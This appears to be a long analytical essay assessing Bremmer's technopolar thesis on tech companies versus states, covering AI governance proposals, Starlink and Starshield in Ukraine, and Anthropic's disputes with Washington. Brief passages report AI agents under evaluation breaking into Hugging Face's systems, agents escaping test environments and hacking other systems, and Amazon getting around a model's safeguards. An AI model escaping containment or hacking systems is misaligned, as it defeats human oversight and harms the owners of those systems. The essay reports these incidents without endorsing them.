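The last institution, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would work to prevent AI crises and respond to those it couldn't prevent. It is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The new board would treat the big technology companies as "systemically important" institutions and deal with them directly. Bremmer and Suleyman thought it dangerous that no one was responsible for open models, so the board would take on that responsibility. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would have the authority and ability to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so.

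### Borrowed authority

The whole plan depends on governments. Bremmer and Suleyman say the board's authority would be "rooted in government support" and that national regulators would back it. But they also say governments "neither understand nor control AI". If that is literally true, an institution that gets its power from governments can't control AI either.

Bremmer and Suleyman can escape the contradiction, but doing so somewhat weakens the technopolar thesis. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Bremmer said that governments still mattered but couldn't shape the outcome by themselves in the near term. A joint body makes sense on this view, because governments have the legal power while companies have the knowledge and speed. But companies that are merely ahead of the law aren't sovereign, and Stephen Walt could have accepted most of this view in 2021.

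The comparison with finance is also weaker than it first appears. The Group of Twenty (G20) created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, and its charter imposes no legal obligations on members. Each year the board names the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. National supervisors then make those banks hold extra capital, which they can do because a bank needs a licence to operate. The board can't order a bank to sell assets, and banks have no seats on it. Bremmer and Suleyman want their board to have a power over AI models that the Financial Stability Board has never had over loans. They do list licensing among the other measures that AI will need, and without it their board would have little basis for that power.

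### Taking down a model that people have already copied

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Bremmer and Suleyman knew that such models were a problem for their plan. They cite Meta's first Llama model, which leaked onto the internet within days of its debut, and concede that governments can do little to stop a model from spreading once someone has trained it.

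A takedown order would still have some effect, because most people get open models from a few websites, chiefly Hugging Face, and a business would hesitate to use a banned one. It would have the least effect on the people it is meant to stop, since a terrorist group that had already downloaded the weights would keep them. Bremmer and Suleyman also suggest that China and the United States could agree on safety limits to build into open models, but anyone who has the weights can remove those limits by retraining the model. The power would be far more useful if the board could block a model before its release, which would mean testing the model first.

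The time available for that depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman warned that large language models would probably become available in open form "just two or three years" after the leading laboratories had developed them. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a similar estimate of two, three or four years at the Council on Foreign Relations. Suleyman replied with more concern than the essay had shown, saying that Chinese developers had just released four very good open models and that the best Chinese models were only slightly below GPT-4.

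The gap has turned out to be much shorter than forecast, which makes the worry more serious. By December 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by some months. A regulator who learns from a closed model that a new ability is dangerous now has months rather than years before anyone can download something similar. Because the best open models come from Chinese companies, a takedown would also need Beijing's agreement.

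### Capture, and the work they left out

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it. "The AI Power Paradox," which Bremmer wrote with the head of an AI company, proposed letting such companies help write the rules that govern them, although he had complained in 2021 that technology companies lobby until they are writing their own rules.

The two authors disclosed Suleyman's position and told governments to guard against capture. Their main safeguard is the state veto, along with seats for scientists, unions and civil society. The veto would let states block bad rules but wouldn't help them pass good ones that the companies had kept off the agenda. Everyone else would also rely on the companies to explain what was technically possible. Their example of a well-mixed forum, the Partnership on AI, is not reassuring, because large technology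 companies, including DeepMind, founded it in 2016 and Suleyman was one of its first co-chairs.

Bremmer gave his best answer at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he admitted that he was "not super comfortable" with hybrid governance. He suggested that he wouldn't choose it if he had ten years to get it right and a more stable American government, but that the matter was too urgent to wait. He also worried that some of the talk about robots taking over the world was a performance meant to distract from things the companies didn't want regulated. Capture might well work that way. Urgency is a good reason to consult companies but a weaker reason to let them sign the agreements, because governments can compel testimony and inspect laboratories without giving anyone a seat at the table.

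Neither Bremmer nor Suleyman has moved further from the industry since. Suleyman left Inflection in 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. Bremmer's company, GZERO Media, produces a series of talks in partnership with Microsoft, including *AI is moving faster than our ability to govern it*. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but their plan would have to work despite ties like these.

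In "An AI Oversight", a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, Marc Rotenberg, who founded the research and advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored earlier policy work. He had already told them in person at the Council on Foreign Relations that governments had been working on AI for almost a decade through the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD adopted principles for AI in 2019, and the G20 endorsed a version of them weeks later.

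Bremmer replied that he knew of the earlier work, but that the leaders of these countries had not made it a priority until AI began to affect what they cared about most, such as relations with China and the war in Ukraine. He is probably right about the leaders, but Rotenberg's complaint also applies to the remedy, because the essay calls for "starting from scratch". Suleyman seemed to drop that idea at the same meeting. He said existing regulators could make a lot of progress, and he strongly agreed with Toner that aviation authorities should handle AI in aircraft.

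### What governments had built by late 2026

The scientific panel now exists, but Bremmer helped create it, so it isn't purely a successful forecast. In October 2023 he joined the UN's advisory body on AI. A former Spanish minister and a Google executive co-chaired the body, and its members included people from OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2024 its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel but did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers.

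The UN General Assembly established its Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 independent experts. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first report, in July 2026, warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This warning is very close to the paradox described in the 2023 article. In September, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. It concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

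The panel can respond to events within months, which the IPCC rarely does. But it only assesses evidence and lacks the power Suleyman wanted, to enter and audit laboratories. It also needs governments to listen. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies decline when they lose the balance between scientific independence and political legitimacy. The United States may be harder to persuade than other countries. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the Trump administration as aggressively dismissing global governance of AI. He expects this to increase China's influence in international organisations, though it may also make those organisations matter less.

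The United States and China have discussed AI but have not agreed on arms control for it. In September 2023, Bremmer predicted that the two would open a channel on AI around that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit, with companies taking part. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to talks that November, but only between governments. Officials met on 14 May 2024, and the result made it "painfully clear" that no grand bargain was near, according to a commentary reposted by DesPardes as *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. By February 2026, Bremmer saw "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI, as GZERO Media (2026) reported from the Munich Security Conference. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found that the two were still moving apart in August.

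Then, in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This was more than Bremmer's remarks in February had suggested was likely. The channel resembles the Cold War hotline, which let leaders talk in a crisis but didn't limit missiles. Two days after the news of the agreement, Bremmer (2026) still said, in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, that the two countries appeared to be heading toward confrontation instead of cooperation.

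Nobody has created a Geotechnology Stability Board. The incident channel would do a small part of its work, but only for two governments, without companies or any power to remove a model. In August, Bremmer (2026) complained in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* that almost nobody was governing AI. Three years earlier, he had told PBS that it would probably take "a few slaps in the face" before the Americans and the Chinese saw how closely they needed to work together. Later in 2026, in *Why AI needs a global referee*, Bremmer still argued for international oversight by comparison with nuclear weapons and financial crises. He also made a newer argument, that startups already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap and increasingly good, so rules made in Washington alone won't reach them.

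## The 2025 revision and the record up to December 2026

Bremmer (2025) revisited his forecast in *The Technopolar Paradox*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 May, four months into Donald Trump's second term. He concluded that none of his three futures had quite arrived and that the world was splitting in two. In China, the state had taken total control of digital space. In the United States, private technologists increasingly shaped national policy, so he called that half technopolar. He expected most rich economies to align reluctantly with the American side and much of the global South to prefer the Chinese one.

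Bremmer thought the globalist future had failed because governments broke up the world market it needed. Washington restricted technology exports, paid companies to build at home and then raised tariffs on almost every country. Apple and Tesla suffered because they had relied on open borders, while Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, benefited from their close ties to the government. Bremmer's critics had expected much the same. He still thought technology companies were gaining power relative to governments in digital space. In his view, the European Union's big technology laws of 2022 had barely reduced the companies' control, and AI had extended their lead because so few firms could afford the computing power and engineers.

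The paradox in the title is that early enthusiasts expected the internet to spread power, but it may be concentrating power instead. Bremmer's question has changed from whether technology companies will rival states to whether open societies can survive the fusion of the two. The new question is a good one, but it makes his thesis harder to refute, because strong companies and strong governments both count as evidence of fusion. Open conflicts between a company and a government remain the best test of the thesis.

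### From escaping the state to capturing it

State capture means that private actors gain control of public policy for their own ends. Bremmer argues that some of his techno-utopians, above all Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, had stopped trying to escape the state and started trying to capture it. He thinks this was partly for practical reasons, because rockets, AI and biotechnology need government support in a way that social networks never did. He also points to ideology. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible, and in 2023 Musk called for a "modern day Sulla", referring to the Roman dictator, though Bremmer allows that Musk may have been joking.

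Bremmer's main evidence is Musk's role in Washington, which Bremmer calls "a leveraged buyout" of the government. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit for cutting federal spending and staff. Bremmer says Musk purged tens of thousands of civil servants, placed loyalists across dozens of agencies and obtained confidential data on millions of Americans while running his own companies.

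Bremmer says a Senate report put Musk's financial gains from the arrangement at $2.37 billion, but that figure measures what Musk might avoid paying, not what he gained. Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee calculated it by adding up the fines and other legal liabilities that Musk's companies faced from federal agencies when Trump took office.

Bremmer warned that the partnership "may yet fray", and it did within weeks. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and on 5 June he and Trump quarrelled in public over Trump's tax and spending bill. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's federal contracts. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat the same day. Congress passed the bill, which ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. In November the government's personnel chief told Reuters that DOGE no longer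 existed as a central body. Musk returned to the White House for a dinner that month.

This looks more like patronage than capture. Trump lent Musk a great deal of power, but Musk couldn't keep it or use it to save a subsidy that mattered to his company. Trump couldn't easily drop Musk either. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. The cryptocurrency industry, once the hope of people who wanted money without governments, did better, winning a federal law for tokens tied to the dollar in July 2025. That fits the turn Bremmer describes, since the industry got what it wanted by asking the state for it.

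### Crimea and Kherson

Bremmer opens the 2025 essay with Starlink, the satellite internet service from Musk's company SpaceX. Within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine and switched on coverage for free. Months later, Ukraine asked for coverage in Russian-occupied Crimea so that its sea drones could attack Russian warships. Musk refused, saying he feared escalation. Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon couldn't persuade him, and that an unelected citizen had "unilaterally thwarted a military operation in an active war zone".

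Most people first heard a more dramatic version, from an extract of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that the *Washington Post* published in September 2023. In it, Musk secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk objected at once, saying that SpaceX had never activated coverage there and that he had turned down a request to activate it as far as Sevastopol, where the Russian fleet was (Snopes, 2023). Within days, Isaacson accepted responsibility for the error (Fortune, 2023). According to the *Post*'s correction, reprinted in Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access*, Musk had already disabled coverage near the coast, and he refused when the Ukrainians discovered this and asked him to turn it on.

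Bremmer's account follows the corrected version. He had also reported part of the story before Isaacson did, telling clients in October 2022 that Musk had described refusing a Ukrainian request over Crimea.

Declining to extend a free service is a smaller act than sabotaging an attack under way. Musk has also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden, who never gave one. If so, his refusal left in place a restriction that American law already imposed. He had no military contract at the time, according to a second article in Fortune (2023).

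Later reporting gives Bremmer a better example than the one he chose because, if it is accurate, Musk took a service away from soldiers who were using it in battle. In July 2025 Reuters (2025) published an investigation of a separate incident in September 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could tell them little. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

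These episodes are hard to explain for Drezner, who expects states to make companies comply on core interests. Ukraine was fighting for its survival and couldn't get SpaceX to change its decisions. But Ukraine had no legal authority over an American company, and the US government, which did, never ordered SpaceX to do anything. The events of 2022 therefore show that a company can get its way against a foreign state that depends on it, but not that SpaceX could have defied Washington.

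### Who limited Starshield?

The Pentagon responded by starting to pay for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023. The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, said the Crimea refusal raised the question of whether future contracts should state explicitly that the military might use a service in war. By 2026 Ukrainian drone pilots were also using Starshield, SpaceX's more heavily encrypted military service. Yet the contracts did not make clear who was responsible for the events of that October.

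On the night before 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones connected through Starshield began losing their connection when they flew fast. The limit settled at about 160 kilometres an hour, which halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Ukraine uses these drones to ram Russia's jet-powered attack drones, some of which can fly at 600 kilometres an hour.

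Musk wrote that the American government owned and controlled Starshield, so the military or the president set its limits. Two days later, Banco and Slattery's Reuters report, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), traced the order to the White House. The report relied on two American officials and a Western one, according to the Ukrainian site h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026), and a senior American official insisted that Trump himself had never made such a request. On 20 October, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the restriction to Musk instead. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, denied that Washington had ordered anything and said the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service, according to h.ua's *Обмеження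 швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026).

Trump declared the service "back" on 22 October, and Ukraine confirmed this two days later, but the limit then returned. SpaceX denied making any change, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). According to Katola's *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (2026), senior Ukrainian officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw the limit as pressure in the peace talks, and the Pentagon offered no explanation. In mid-November two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that the limit was still in place.

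If the White House gave the order, SpaceX was an instrument of state power, as Walt would expect. If Musk decided alone, a contractor weakened a country at war that Washington had been supporting, and the defence secretary said the company was within its rights. The public evidence doesn't settle which happened. That uncertainty is the best support for Bremmer's 2025 idea of fusion, because a company and a government this closely tied can each blame the other, leaving Ukraine with nobody to hold responsible.

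### Anthropic against the administration

Washington's two clashes with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, are much better documented. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the end of February Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk to national security", a label no American firm had ever received. He also said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, though the Council on Foreign Relations noted that he gave his own department six months to manage the change. Meanwhile, the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran.

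Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The larger legal question of whether the government can treat a company's contractual limits as a security threat is unresolved, according to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute.

The second clash came in June. Anthropic had released a model called Fable, and Amazon, one of its investors, found a way around some of the model's safeguards. The administration used export controls to forbid anyone abroad, and any foreigner in the United States, from using Fable. Anthropic took this as an order to shut the model down and did so. The columnist Ross Douthat recounts the affair in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026). Anthropic released a successor,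 Fable 5.2, in November.

These events fit poorly with the idea that technology companies direct the US state. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* describes the state seizing control of firms whose technology has become critical, the reverse of Bremmer's capture. In an interview that GZERO Media (2026) published in March, the Brookings scholar Thomas Wright similarly warned Bremmer that officials could partly nationalise an AI company or "burn it to the ground".

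Bremmer could reply that he predicted impunity only for "politically endorsed" companies, and Anthropic wasn't one. But a president who grants that endorsement can withdraw it, as Musk found. Bremmer writes that China's technology firms serve at the pleasure of Xi Jinping, and on this evidence some American firms come close to serving at Trump's. The main difference is the courts. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win at least a first round, which Jack Ma could not have done in Beijing.

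### Rules in Washington and Brussels

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the AI laws that technology leaders had asked for, which suggests that their companies were not writing American policy. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". By 4 December, three major proposals were before Congress and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

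Some of the most powerful men in technology asked for binding rules and didn't get them. This counts against the idea that the industry controls Washington as a bloc, but only weakly, because asking for a law carries little risk when it is unlikely to pass, and Sacks is a technology investor himself. Part of the industry benefits from having no rules, so one faction may still be getting its way.

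Bremmer expected Europe to be timid with American technology firms. He wrote in 2025 that Brussels was under pressure to soften its AI rules for them, and that governments hesitated to confront them for fear of Washington. He was partly right, since the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses that November. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

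The investigation may not lead to a fine, and some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. If the Commission does penalise either company, Washington's reaction will be good evidence for or against Bremmer's claim that the American state shields its technology firms. It would be odd, though, for Washington to protect Anthropic.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies also use Chinese AI, which does not fit easily with the two-bloc picture. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that large American companies as well as startups were adopting Chinese open-weight models, partly because the models are easy to customise. The Record, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the examples. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep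 the models out of federal contract work.

In Bremmer's scheme, the rest of the world chooses between American and Chinese technology, and American companies are supposed to make up the American side. But using a Chinese model doesn't amount to joining China's bloc, because Beijing can't switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. Open weights give users an independence that neither Starshield nor Fable offered, though users still depend on the developer for new versions.

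### Who holds the switch

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal quotes Bremmer's 2021 essay with approval and describes technology companies' power as "comparable, in some respects" to that of countries. He notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He thinks the companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax. But he also calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China as its poles, and says that who should govern AI is still an open question.

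Lindsay Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, goes further and denies that the nation-state is still the primary actor in great-power competition, though she grants that states are not mere bystanders. She notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has a market value between the annual GDPs of Japan and Germany. That comparison is weak, because GDP measures a year's output, while market value is what investors will pay for all of a company's future profits. Her better evidence is that AI companies now do work that once belonged to intelligence agencies. Anthropic, for example, said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target American warships.

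Douthat draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Fable shutdown. If the world's economies run on American models, he writes, Washington will control the "on-off switch", and every other country has now seen it used. He can imagine the struggle ending in nationalisation in all but name or in a corporate takeover of government. His argument supports Bremmer's prediction that other countries will come under pressure to align, but in his account the American state applies that pressure.

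Bremmer has been saying less about whether states or technology companies are ahead. On 30 November, in *How AI is changing what it means to be human* (Bremmer 2026), he listed governments, corporations, schools and families among those struggling to keep pace with AI and warned that people could end up "in service to the technology".

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
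| Globalists win (Bremmer, 2021) | Export controls and tariffs divided the market they needed, although Chinese open-weight models still crossed the divide. |
| National champions win (Bremmer, 2021) | The closest of the three. Beijing controls its companies, and Washington rewards some of its own and punishes others. |
| Techno-utopians win (Bremmer, 2021) | No company replaced a state. Leading founders sought office, contracts and favourable laws instead. |
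| Technopolar America, statist China, others align (Bremmer, 2025) | Right about China. In America, Musk lost his position and Anthropic faced government bans. Europe gained new powers over American AI firms but had yet to fine one under them. |
| States probably prevail (Walt, 2021) | Largely right about Washington and Beijing, but Ukraine could not control a service it fought with. |
| Companies give way on core national interests (Drezner, 2022 and 2024) | Mixed. Anthropic shut down Fable but fought the Pentagon in court. |
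| Power passes to protocols (Khanna and Srinivasan, 2021) | Little sign of it. The cryptocurrency industry sought and won a federal law. |
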